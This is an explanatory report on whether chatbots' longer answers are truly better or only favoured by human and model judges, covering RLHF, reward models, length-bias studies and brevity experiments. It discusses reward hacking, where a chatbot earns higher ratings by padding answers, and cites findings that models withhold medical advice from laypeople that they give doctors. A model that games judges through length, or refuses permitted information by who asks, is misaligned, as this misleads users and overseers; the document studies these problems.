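# Are longer, more detailed chatbot answers better, or only judged better?

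## How chatbots are trained on judgements of their answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text one word or word-fragment at a time. Part of their training uses judgements of their own answers. A person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers then adjust the chatbot to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Researchers call this preference optimization. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

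Chatbots trained on judgements of their answers tend to give longer answers, and longer answers tend to win comparisons. One explanation is that longer answers contain more of the correct information the asker needs. Another is length bias, a preference for longer answers beyond what their useful content explains. Both explanations predict the same winner in an ordinary comparison, so it helps to know what the judges see and how training uses their verdicts.

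### Comparing two answers

A language model that has had only its first training, on huge amounts of web text, continues questions more than it answers them, so later training can shorten answers as well as lengthen them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at that early stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a finished chatbot, answered in two sentences.

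RLHF has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the chatbot on sample questions and answers, so that it replies in the right format. Next they collect comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that can score any answer. Finally they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

The chatbot writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater compares them side by side. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the usual one, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers at once, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. Developers usually discard most of this detail before training and keep only which answer in each pair the rater chose. The data therefore don't show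 whether a rater chose a longer answer because it made a useful second point or because its length impressed them.

Human comparisons are expensive, and much preference data now comes from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or grade a single answer. The judge gets roughly the same instructions as a person would. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat ability, which includes instructions to consider "depth" and "level of detail" and, a few lines later, not to let length influence the verdict. The difficulty is that the judge has to distinguish detail from length to follow both instructions.

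### From verdicts to a trained chatbot

A reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. To fit these numbers to the raters' choices, developers use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. With *r* for an answer's score:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

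Under this formula, the further A's score is above B's, the more likely a rater is to pick A. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made, without taking their reasons into account.

Two methods are common in the next step. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty subtracts points as the chatbot's word probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy, which discourages it from getting high scores with gibberish. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers, making the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected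 ones.

Even a slight preference for longer answers in the comparisons can have a large effect on the chatbot. Suppose raters see pairs that differ only in length and pick the longer answer 60 times in 100. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher. Longer answers can get this higher score on any subject, so training pushes the chatbot to write them. The KL penalty limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

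Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, looked for such a bonus directly. They took an ordinary reward model, trained on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, and had it score 4,000 answers from a chatbot that had only been through the first step. Scores rose strongly with length. They concluded that this conflicts with what people want, since length alone should not determine whether an answer is helpful. That is true, but scores would also rise with length if the longer answers in the sample were more helpful.

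Lambert prints two answers that show how hard it is to judge by reading whether a longer answer is better. Both explain what RLHF is, and they come from versions of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before and after a form of DPO designed to control length. The later version's answer is still longer, with numbered lists and headings, and Lambert judges the information in the two to be similar. A reader could disagree, because the longer answer also covers inverse reinforcement learning, a related technique, though it is debatable whether anyone who asked the question needed to hear about it.

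Preference training is also only one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers now use automatic checkers to test whether an answer is right, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however long it is. Judged comparisons matter most for open-ended replies, where no such checker exists.

### Why length and preference go together

Take a pile of comparisons in which the longer answer won more often than not. At least three different things could have produced it.

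The extra words in a longer answer may carry content that the asker needs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims to remove length bias, but it acknowledges, as an observation from practice, that people often favour more detailed answers, that they typically rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief and vague ones, and that some users explicitly ask for more detail. This seems right for many questions, since an answer that gives only one cause is worse for someone who needs two, even though it is shorter.

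Length by itself may also impress raters, who can see it at a glance but need time to check that each sentence is true and useful. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that raters are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may link length with quality without noticing. Lambert suggests that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone in a hurry. These proposals about raters' thinking need testing.

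If longer answers usually contain more of what askers need, length is a reasonable clue to quality, and a hurried judge who relies on it will be right more often than wrong. This becomes a problem when developers train a chatbot on such judges' ratings, because the chatbot can then earn higher ratings by making its answers longer without making them better.

Something else may also produce both the length and the win. A stronger model may write answers that are both longer and better, without the extra words making them better. Some preference data pairs answers from a stronger model with answers from a weaker one. Lambert describes how the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. The label therefore records which model wrote the answer. If the larger model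 also writes at greater length, the chosen answers will tend to be longer whether or not the extra words improve them.

Hard questions, like strong models, can make long answers and clear wins occur together. A hard question draws long answers from any competent chatbot, and a strong chatbot is likely to outperform a weak one on it. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the question cannot by itself favour the longer one. The effect appears when someone pools scores across prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with pooling, which is that comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula fix scores only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model may therefore score every answer to a hard prompt highly, even if nothing in the raters' choices supports those high scores.

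In principle, one could separate these explanations by cutting the extra words and asking the judge again. If the words carried needed content, the trimmed answer is worse and should win less often. If they only impressed the judge, the trimmed answer wins less often but is as good as before. If the original was longer and better because a stronger model wrote it, the trimmed answer still wins. Real answers will often involve a mix of all three.

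Collecting more ordinary comparisons will not show how length affects judgements. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many different reward functions fit the same preferences however much data one collects, so a feature that has no bearing on quality can be indistinguishable from one that matters. They call a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are held fixed. Length is hard to classify this way, because it can affect judgements through several mechanisms at once and is partly informative about quality. To separate these mechanisms, researchers have to alter the answers deliberately, get independent verdicts on correctness, or make stronger assumptions.

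### Four kinds of added words

A word count also doesn't show what the words are. *BiasReducer* (2026) usefully lists a bias about length separately from a bias towards verbosity, meaning unnecessary detail or repetition. A finer division helps answer this report's question.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread didn't rise, and the short answer is "Your yeast was probably dead. Check the date on the packet and buy fresh yeast if it has passed." A longer answer might add any of these sentences.

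| Added words | Example | What the asker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A further likely cause | "A cold kitchen also slows dough, so leave it longer or somewhere warmer." | A second thing to check and fix |
| A true but unneeded detail | "Baker's yeast is a single-celled fungus, and ale brewers use the same species." | Nothing that helps with the loaf |
| A restatement | "So if the yeast is no longer alive, the bread will not rise." | Nothing new |
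| A confident error | "Next time, stir the yeast into boiling water first to wake it up." | Advice that kills the yeast |

Each sentence is thirteen words long, so a bonus for length alone would reward them all about equally. Only the sentence about the cold kitchen makes the answer more complete. The restatement and the sentence about the fungus are padding, meaning words that add nothing the asker can use.

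Whether a detail is padding depends on who is asking. A biology student might welcome the detail about the fungus, but a baker who has already said that the dough stood by a warm oven doesn't need the one about the cold kitchen. The error differs from padding because the asker can act on it.

### Three measures of "better"

Preference training measures answers by whether a rater or an LLM judge prefers them. The usual summary of these preferences is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's answer to another's. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model learns from human approval and has no access to a true rating of what is good for people, so training can exploit any gap between the two. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

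A gold label is a judgement of correctness that researchers treat as true. It can come from an answer key, a full set of tests for a piece of code, or careful experts with no time limit. In mathematics, developers can build preference pairs directly from these labels, using a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. The question about the flat loaf has no answer key, so its label would have to come from an experienced baker who reads every sentence and takes as long as necessary.

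Raters judge an answer before seeing what it helps a reader do. In the bread example, they click before anyone knows whether the next loaf will rise. That depends on the advice being correct, and also on the reader finding the useful sentence, understanding it and acting on it.

A rater with little time might compare the short answer with a long one that adds the fungus, the restatement and the boiling water. Both give the same diagnosis, but the long one also offers some science, a summary and a tip for next time, so the rater may well choose it. The baker rejects it because boiling water kills yeast. If the person with the flat loaf follows the long answer, they buy a fresh packet, pour boiling water over it and get another flat loaf, whereas the short answer would have led to bread if dead yeast was the problem. If the hurried rater does choose the long answer, that choice enters the preference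 data as a win, and the reward model learns to score similar answers more highly.

If the long answer mentioned the cold kitchen instead of the boiling water, in the same number of words, a rater who goes by length would like it just as much. The baker would now approve of it too, and a reader in a cold house would be better off than with the short answer. But a correct long answer doesn't always help the reader more than a short one. Six hundred words of true statements about dough can satisfy the baker and still fail a reader who gives up before the part about yeast.

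## The argument that longer answers are more complete

The case for longer answers has four steps:

1. Many questions need several pieces of content.
2. Short answers leave some of those pieces out.
3. Preference training leads chatbots to add the missing pieces.
4. Part of the growth in length is therefore real improvement.

The conclusion applies to only part of the growth in answer length. If a chatbot adds two sentences the asker needs and four she doesn't, it has improved but has also added padding, so someone can accept this argument and still believe in length bias. Researchers need training runs to learn what preference training adds, but they can test the argument's other steps without them. They can check how much content questions call for, what is lost when answers get shorter, and whether the extra content is worth the time it takes to read.

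### How much content a question needs

Many questions have more than one answer. A loaf of bread, for example, can come out flat for several reasons. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on 1,094 questions for which sources document more than one answer. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) listed the facts that a good answer to a prompt should contain. They retrieved documents on the subject, then used language models to split them into single statements and rate each one for its relevance to the prompt and its importance to the topic. The lists averaged about 11 facts for biographies, 7 for a set of prompts on 38 topics, and 10 for prompts based on web texts such as how-to guides.

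Both teams picked material with several parts, so their counts don't show how often people ask chatbots such questions. Some questions need very little. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two of its authors labelled each stretch of text in 500 answers from ten models by the job it did. When a factual question came with the text it referred to, the answers consisted mostly of what the authors call the minimal answer. Across all five datasets, about 18% of the content was irrelevant and another 5% was conversational. Additional information made up 21% and explanation about 12%, which the authors think a chatbot can drop when a concise answer is enough.

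The disagreement about length is over that last third of the content. A person who wants to know which film won a prize doesn't need the explanation, but a person deciding whether to stop taking a medicine probably does. The first step of the argument therefore holds for advice, diagnosis and open-ended explanation, but fails for many simple look-ups.

### What answers leave out

Chatbots often give an incomplete answer even when they know something about the subject. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the three strongest models missed every documented answer on fewer than 3% of the questions. Much more often, they gave one documented answer and left out another. As models got larger, the share of questions on which they gave only some of the documented answers rose from 17% to 59%, because the large models partly answered many questions on which the small ones had given none of them.

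Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, made the task easier. They gave five open models 500 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with three background texts for each, and told the models to answer comprehensively. They then measured the share of relevant facts from the texts that each answer included. The models' averages ran from 0.66 to 0.71 on one automatic measure and from 0.73 to 0.83 on another. Neither measure is fully reliable. The researchers checked 50 outputs of each by hand and found 66% fully correct for the first and 88% for the second. People who post on the forum also want a simplified account, so some of the omissions may have improved the answers.

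Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at making claims the evidence supports than at covering the facts on the list. Their figures agree for biographies and web-text prompts, but for three of the six models on the 38-topic set, the share of listed facts covered was higher than the share of claims supported. The biography scores are also strangely low. The best model covered 11% of the listed facts, and the retrieved evidence supported only 14% of its claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, also asked for biographies of 183 people, but from a different model, and found support for more than 90% of the claims by checking Wikipedia and then Google. The low scores in *Beyond Precision* are therefore probably due largely to a poor match between the answers and the documents the researchers retrieved.

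Any of these omissions can have a cause other than brevity. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what chatbots leave out of medical advice, varied who seemed to be asking. A model would give a doctor a schedule for coming off a drug gradually but refuse to give it to a patient, a problem that longer answers wouldn't fix. On actions where such caution comes into play, models included the recommended step 13 percentage points less often for laypeople than for physicians.

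*IatroBench* also raises doubt about whether judges notice omissions. Its main LLM judge recorded no harm from omission in 87% of the cases where a more structured check found some. Comparing two answers side by side may help, since the longer one can reveal something the shorter one lacks, but the comparison won't reveal a warning that both answers leave out.

*Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) compared omissions in original answers and in answers shortened with MinimalLM, a method that limits the length of a model's answers without retraining it. An automatic judge found requested information missing from 12.6% of the originals and 22.9% of the shortened answers. The judge agreed only weakly with people (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the authors also read a sample themselves. They judged none of 24 MinimalLM answers incomplete, compared with 16 of 24 that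 the model produced without the method's guardrails. These small samples suggest that careful shortening removes much less requested content than careless shortening. A fixed length target can also lengthen answers that are already brief. MinimalLM made one 183-token answer 42% longer.

### What a chatbot cuts when the user wants brevity

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) studied assistants that save notes about a user and apply them to later questions. A person who once asks for shorter answers might then get them on every subject, including those where they would have wanted the details. Cahyono separated the content an asker needs from content that is merely useful, and counted how much of each survived in the shorter answers.

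He built 100 everyday scenarios across 25 areas of life. Each has two or three critical items, which would change the decision or protect the user, and two or three optional items, which are accurate but safe to drop. In one scenario, a storm has cut off the power and the user asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. The assistant's memory includes that the user has an attached garage. The critical items are never to run the generator indoors or in a garage, because of carbon monoxide, and to keep it away from doors, windows and vents, with carbon monoxide alarms inside the house.

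The split between critical and optional items matters because brevity would look harmless if everything a shorter answer left out were labelled optional. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 400 candidate scenarios, and GPT-6.1 Terra then rated the items without seeing their labels. It rated 752 of 818 critical items as critical and 1,038 of 1,178 optional items as merely helpful. It also checked each scenario against nine criteria, including whether leaving out any critical item could lead to a harmful, costly or uninformed choice. Cahyono used a fixed rule to pick 100 of the 161 scenarios that passed both checks, and read all 100 himself. No doctor, lawyer or other expert checked them, so the labels are less reliable than labels from careful specialists.

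To shorten the answers, Cahyono added one line to the assistant's memory, "Prefers short, simple answers", and kept the question and the other facts the same. Five inexpensive models each gave 200 answers with the line and 200 without it. Two other models rated each item as present, vague or absent, and an item counted as dropped only if both rated it absent.

Without the line, between 4% and 16% of answers dropped at least one critical item, compared with 12% to 64% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. Its median answer shrank from 482 words to 38, and the share of its answers that dropped a critical item rose from 16% to 64%. Between 78% and 96% of the answers with such gaps gave no sign that anything was missing, so a user had no reason to follow up.

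Cahyono also measured the share of items that survived. The figures pool answers given with three kinds of memory: the preference for short answers, a description of the user as anxious about detailed information and bad with numbers, and both together. Cahyono compared these with answers given with neither in memory.

| Model | Median words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
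| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 0.88 → 0.70 | 0.45 → 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 0.96 → 0.89 | 0.61 → 0.37 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 162 → 108 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.47 → 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 279 → 146 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.58 → 0.41 |

Every model lost some critical items and more of the optional ones, contrary to Cahyono's prediction that models would cut both equally. Claude Haiku 5.5 cut nearly half its words, losing 4 points of critical content and 17 points of optional content, which is roughly what a sensible human editor would aim for.

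When shortened, Gemini's answers lost 18 points of critical content and GPT-6 Luna's lost 3, but these losses aren't directly comparable because Gemini cut more than four-fifths of its words and Luna cut a third. Gemini's full answers included 88% of the critical items in 478 words, while Luna's shortened answers included 94% in 108 words. Even on optional items, Luna's ordinary answers of 162 words did about as well as Gemini's, which were three times as long. Some of Gemini's other 300 or so words may have been useful in ways the item lists missed, but they didn't make its answers more complete by this test.

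Length is a reasonable guide to completeness when comparing answers from the same model, but a poor one when comparing different models. Within models, answers written under one of the memory cues omitted a critical item 14 percentage points more often, but the gap fell to 3 points at the same word count. Most of the extra omissions were therefore associated with shorter answers, which is consistent with the argument for longer answers. Gemini and DeepSeek are partial exceptions, with gaps of 10 and 6 points at equal length, so the cues also changed what their answers included. Gemini seems easily disrupted in general, since adding three irrelevant lines to its memory raised the share of its answers missing a critical item from 16% to 28%.

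A short answer can still include a warning. With the brevity line in memory, Gemini's answer about the generator fell from 333 words to 23 and still told the user to keep it at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. The judges disagreed about whether the answer conveyed the warning about garages, so that warning counted as kept. The answer isn't very good, though, because it suggests a covered porch, which is usually part of the house, and never mentions carbon monoxide. A reader who doesn't know why the 20 feet matter might well pick the porch.

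Cahyono also tested a more careful way to shorten answers. The model first listed one to three things the user had to know, without looking at the user's preferences, and then wrote a short answer that had to include them. He tested this under heavier pressure to be brief, with an anxious user who preferred short answers and also asked the assistant to keep it simple. The share of answers with a critical gap fell from 68% to 44% for Gemini, from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek and from 26% to 17% for Luna. Just telling the models not to leave out anything important helped less for four of the five. Some of the improvement may come from the extra words the required points add, and every model still left critical gaps more often than it did with no pressure to be brief.

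The effect on readers is much less clear. Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play the user, read each reply and say what it would do. A judge marked 20% of its plans as harmful or uninformed after ordinary answers and 22% after answers written under the brevity line, a difference that could easily be chance. With the anxious description added, the figure was 23%, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. Luna may already have known more about carbon monoxide than a person with a new generator would. These results show that shortening removes needed content, but not how often it would harm human readers.

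### When the next paragraph isn't worth reading

Even if longer answers are more complete, the longest isn't necessarily the best. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the flat loaf in blocks of 40 words, starting with the most useful. Each block's net value is what it's worth to the reader minus 2 for the time and attention it takes. A judge who likes length adds 3 to the net value of every block. The numbers are invented.

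| Blocks so far | What the newest block covers | Its worth | Real value so far | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dead yeast and how to test for it | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | A cold kitchen | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | Too much salt | 3 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 | Old flour | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | A summary | 0 | 10 | 25 |

The reader does best with three blocks, or 120 words, but the judge rates the full five-block answer highest. Its score would keep rising with every added block, because the bonus of 3 outweighs the reading penalty of 2 even when a block is worth nothing.

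Suppose a researcher compares only the 40-word answer with the 200-word one. The judge picks the longer answer, and so would a careful reader, since its real value is 10 and the shorter answer's is 8. The researcher would correctly report that the longer answer is better but wouldn't notice that 80 of its words are surplus. Comparing the 120-word answer with the 200-word one would reveal this, because a careful reader would score the 120-word answer 3 points higher and the judge would score it 3 points lower. A study that finds detailed answers better than very brief ones is therefore not evidence against length bias, however carefully the researchers checked the content.

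The best length also depends on the reader. If a reader with dough on their hands rated the effort of reading each block at 5 instead of 2, two blocks would be best. Someone who enjoys reading about bread might rate it at zero and be happy with four or five.

The later parts of a long answer can do more harm than good, because they are more likely to contain mistakes. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words and checked every claim. The share of claims with support fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9% over the same range. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the 500-word biography is more complete, with nearly five times as many correct claims as the 100-word one, but it also has between eight and nine times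 as many errors.

The researchers tested three explanations for the decline. One was that early mistakes cause later ones, but when they put an error in the first sentence of a biography and had the model continue, the rest was as accurate as before. Another was that a long text is harder to continue accurately, but a 200-word section on someone's career was about equally accurate whether it followed 100 words or 400. Accuracy did depend on how much the model had to write about one topic. Asked for 400 words on a single part of someone's life, GPT-4o was 2 to 3 points less accurate than when it could split the 400 words between two parts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and starts using less certain ones. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may be able to write more before this happens.

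Extra claims can also add little coverage. For the 38-topic prompts in *Beyond Precision*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the reference list and covered 44% of the list. GPT-4o mini made about five claims per fact and covered 43%. The evidence supported 39% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 29% of Gemini's. Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer answers are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better factuality.

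On one medical test, scores also leveled off as answers got longer. The test, HealthBench Professional, scores answers against checklists of what a good reply should contain. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several models working together on diagnosis, reports that system's scores by length over 525 cases. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 out of 1, those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The length groups cover different questions, so some of the shortest answers may have scored badly for reasons other than length.

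The benchmark also has a counterpart to the reading cost in the bread example. As *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets out, it adjusts a score *s* for an answer of $\ell$ characters like this:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

The length adjustment subtracts about 3 points out of 100 for each extra 1,000 characters. In the report's comparison, Claude Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment and loses by 57.8 to 59.1 after it. Each model's drop in score implies that Opus's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and Sol's about 3,100. Opus met more of the checklist, but whether that made its answers better depends on whether 3 points is a fair deduction for having to read another 1,000 characters.

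When MDIA's developers told it to write less, its average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and its score rose slightly, from 0.617 to 0.627. If those scores include the same length adjustment, the cut alone should have added about 4.7 points, but the actual gain was about 1. The shorter answers would then have lost 3 or 4 points of checklist content, which is a modest loss for a 36% cut.

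### A measure that stops counting

Researchers who study long answers often use a score that rewards completeness only up to a limit. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, and it goes by the name F1@K. A program splits an answer *y* into single claims and checks each against an outside source. With *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, the score combines two quantities:

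$$\text{Precision}(y) = \frac{S}{S+N} \qquad\qquad \text{Recall@}K(y) = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

$$F_1@K(y) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision}(y) \cdot \text{Recall@}K(y)}{\text{Precision}(y) + \text{Recall@}K(y)}$$

Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall measures how close the answer comes to providing *K* supported facts, the number a reader is assumed to want. If no claim is supported, the score is zero.

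If *K* = 64, a short answer with 16 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 16/64 = 0.25 and a score of 0.40. A long answer with 64 supported claims and 16 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, so it scores much higher, at 0.89, despite its errors. Making it half as long again, with 96 supported and 24 unsupported claims, leaves its score at 0.89.

If *K* is 16, however, the same short answer scores a perfect 1 and beats the same long one, which stays at 0.89. The choice of *K* determines how much completeness counts, so it settles much of the dispute about length before anyone reads an answer.

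The limit also doesn't fully stop padding from raising a score. If the long answer adds 40 true but trivial facts, its recall stays at 1 but its precision rises to 104/120, or 0.87, which raises its score to 0.93. The fact that baker's yeast is a fungus would count as much as the fact that a cold kitchen slows dough, provided both passed any relevance check.

F1@K remains in use. *FactReasoner* (2025) and *FactCorrector* (2026) both describe it as a standard way to assess long answers. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to test a training method meant to make answers both accurate and thorough. They set *K* to 32 for one test and 64 for two others. They wanted recall in the score because training on precision alone pushes a model towards cautious answers that say little.

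Dejl and colleagues object that a good *K* is hard to choose and that the score doesn't show which facts are missing. Jafari and colleagues raise a more serious problem for judging whether longer answers are better. They say Wei and colleagues set *K* at the median number of claims that a collection of models produced. If chatbots get wordier, a new *K* chosen this way will rise too, and answers that once counted as complete will start to look incomplete. A standard that rises with the length of the models' answers can't show whether the added length made them better.

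Their alternative is to list the relevant facts from outside sources and weight each by importance. An answer's recall is the total weight of the facts it covers divided by the total weight of the list. If each block's worth in the bread example were its weight, the first block alone would give a recall of 0.50, the first two 0.80 and the first three 0.95. The fourth would bring it to 1, and the summary would add nothing. When Jafari and colleagues scored real answers with importance weights, they found that models cover the most important facts better than they cover the list as a whole. This fits Cahyono's finding that models under pressure to be brief drop optional content first.

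## How much of the gain from preference training remains at equal length

Researchers can estimate how much of the gain from preference training comes from better content, rather than added length, by comparing answers of the same length from models with and without that training. In the earliest experiments, very little of the gain remained in some cases. Newer models can keep most or all of it, although their answers still tend to get much longer unless the training discourages length.

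### Sorting answers by length

The founding study is *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They took 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already learned from sample answers and trained them further with PPO, separately for each of three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. For RLCD, a model wrote both answers and was instructed to make the rejected one unhelpful, so no human judges were involved.

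PPO made the answers longer in all three cases, and the reward models gave them higher scores. To find out how much of the rise in score was due to length, the researchers took four steps:

1. They sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one).
2. Within each bin, they subtracted the average score before training from the average score after it.
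3. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers.
4. They divided the result by the total rise in score.

With $n_b$ for the number of answers in bin *b* and $\bar r$ for an average score:

$$\text{non-length share} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right) \big/ \sum_b n_b}{\bar r^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r^{\,\text{before}}}$$

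Suppose there are only two length bins, short and long. Before training, 80 answers are short and score 1 on average, while 20 are long and score 3, so the overall average is 1.4. After training, 20 are short and score 1.2, while 80 are long and score 3.2, so the overall average is 2.8. The overall average rose by 1.4, but the average within each bin rose by only 0.2. The non-length share of the gain is therefore 0.2 divided by 1.4, or about 14%, and the rest comes from writing more long answers.

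Singhal and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO were as follows.

| Preferences | Average tokens | Total gain in score | Gain within bins | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the answers more than doubled in length, so few bins contained answers from both before and after training. The researchers repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens. The share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15.1%, but the total gain was much smaller, at 0.20. With the same stronger penalty, the share was 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD.

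Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers had little room to get longer. They were already long before training, and the researchers cut all answers off at 256 tokens. Two of the three post-training Stack answers they print stop mid-sentence.

These shares also describe the reward models' scores, which aren't the same as quality. If a trained answer scores higher because it adds a second cause the asker needs to know about, this method attributes the improvement to length.

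### Why the reward models favoured length

The preferences leaned only slightly towards longer answers. Always guessing that the longer answer won would be right for 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. But across eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

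Singhal and colleagues followed the reward models through training to see how this happened. On most pairs, the models gave the two answers nearly equal scores, so they had learned little from those pairs. The pairs they predicted confidently and correctly were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. When they were confident and wrong, they had usually favoured a longer answer that lost. The finished WebGPT reward model picked the winner 61.5% of the time, about 6 points better than always picking the longer answer.

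Whether preference training lengthens answers also depends on its goal. When the goal is harmlessness, a short refusal is often enough. A reward model for harmlessness, which the team trained on Anthropic's data, gave slightly lower scores to longer answers, and PPO with that model didn't make answers longer.

### Rewarding only length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked at nothing but length. For an answer *y* and a target length *L*, the reward was:

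$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward depended only on how close an answer was to that length, so even nonsense could earn the maximum reward of 1. On WebGPT, an answer of 100 tokens earned a reward of 0.64, one of 156 tokens earned 1 and one of 200 tokens earned 0.72.

The results were compared by simulated annotators from AlpacaFarm, a system that uses OpenAI models to imitate human raters. Singhal and colleagues warn that these annotators may themselves favour length. The table gives each method's win rate against the model before PPO, with average length in tokens in brackets. The last column shows the result of taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model, with no further training.

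| Preferences | Ordinary PPO | Length-only PPO | Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone, with a KL penalty, did about as well as training on human or simulated preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, the judges' preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain this, because the training changed more than length. On WebGPT, the length-trained model won 56% of its comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. RLCD showed the same pattern.

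Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. The penalty discourages repetitive text, so the model may have learned to lengthen its answers with more description instead. Without the penalty, answers were even longer but did little or no better than the starting model's on WebGPT and RLCD, which supports this explanation. Another possibility is that the longest of eight answers is often one where the model rambled, which would make it unusually easy to beat.

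The experiment is strong evidence that these reward models were poor. The WebGPT model had learned from about 18,000 human choices, yet training on its scores beat training on answer length alone by only 2 percentage points. The experiment is weaker evidence about what judges like, because training on length alone also changed the content of the answers.

### Shorter answers that did as well

In the same study, Singhal and colleagues tested more directly whether the extra length was worth having by comparing ordinary PPO with several methods that limit length. On WebGPT, three of these methods reduced the average answer from 230 tokens to between 127 and 139. Simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers in 48% or 49% of comparisons, close enough to an even split that the difference could be chance. The reward model had led the chatbot to write about 90 extra tokens that didn't make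 the annotators more likely to prefer its answers.

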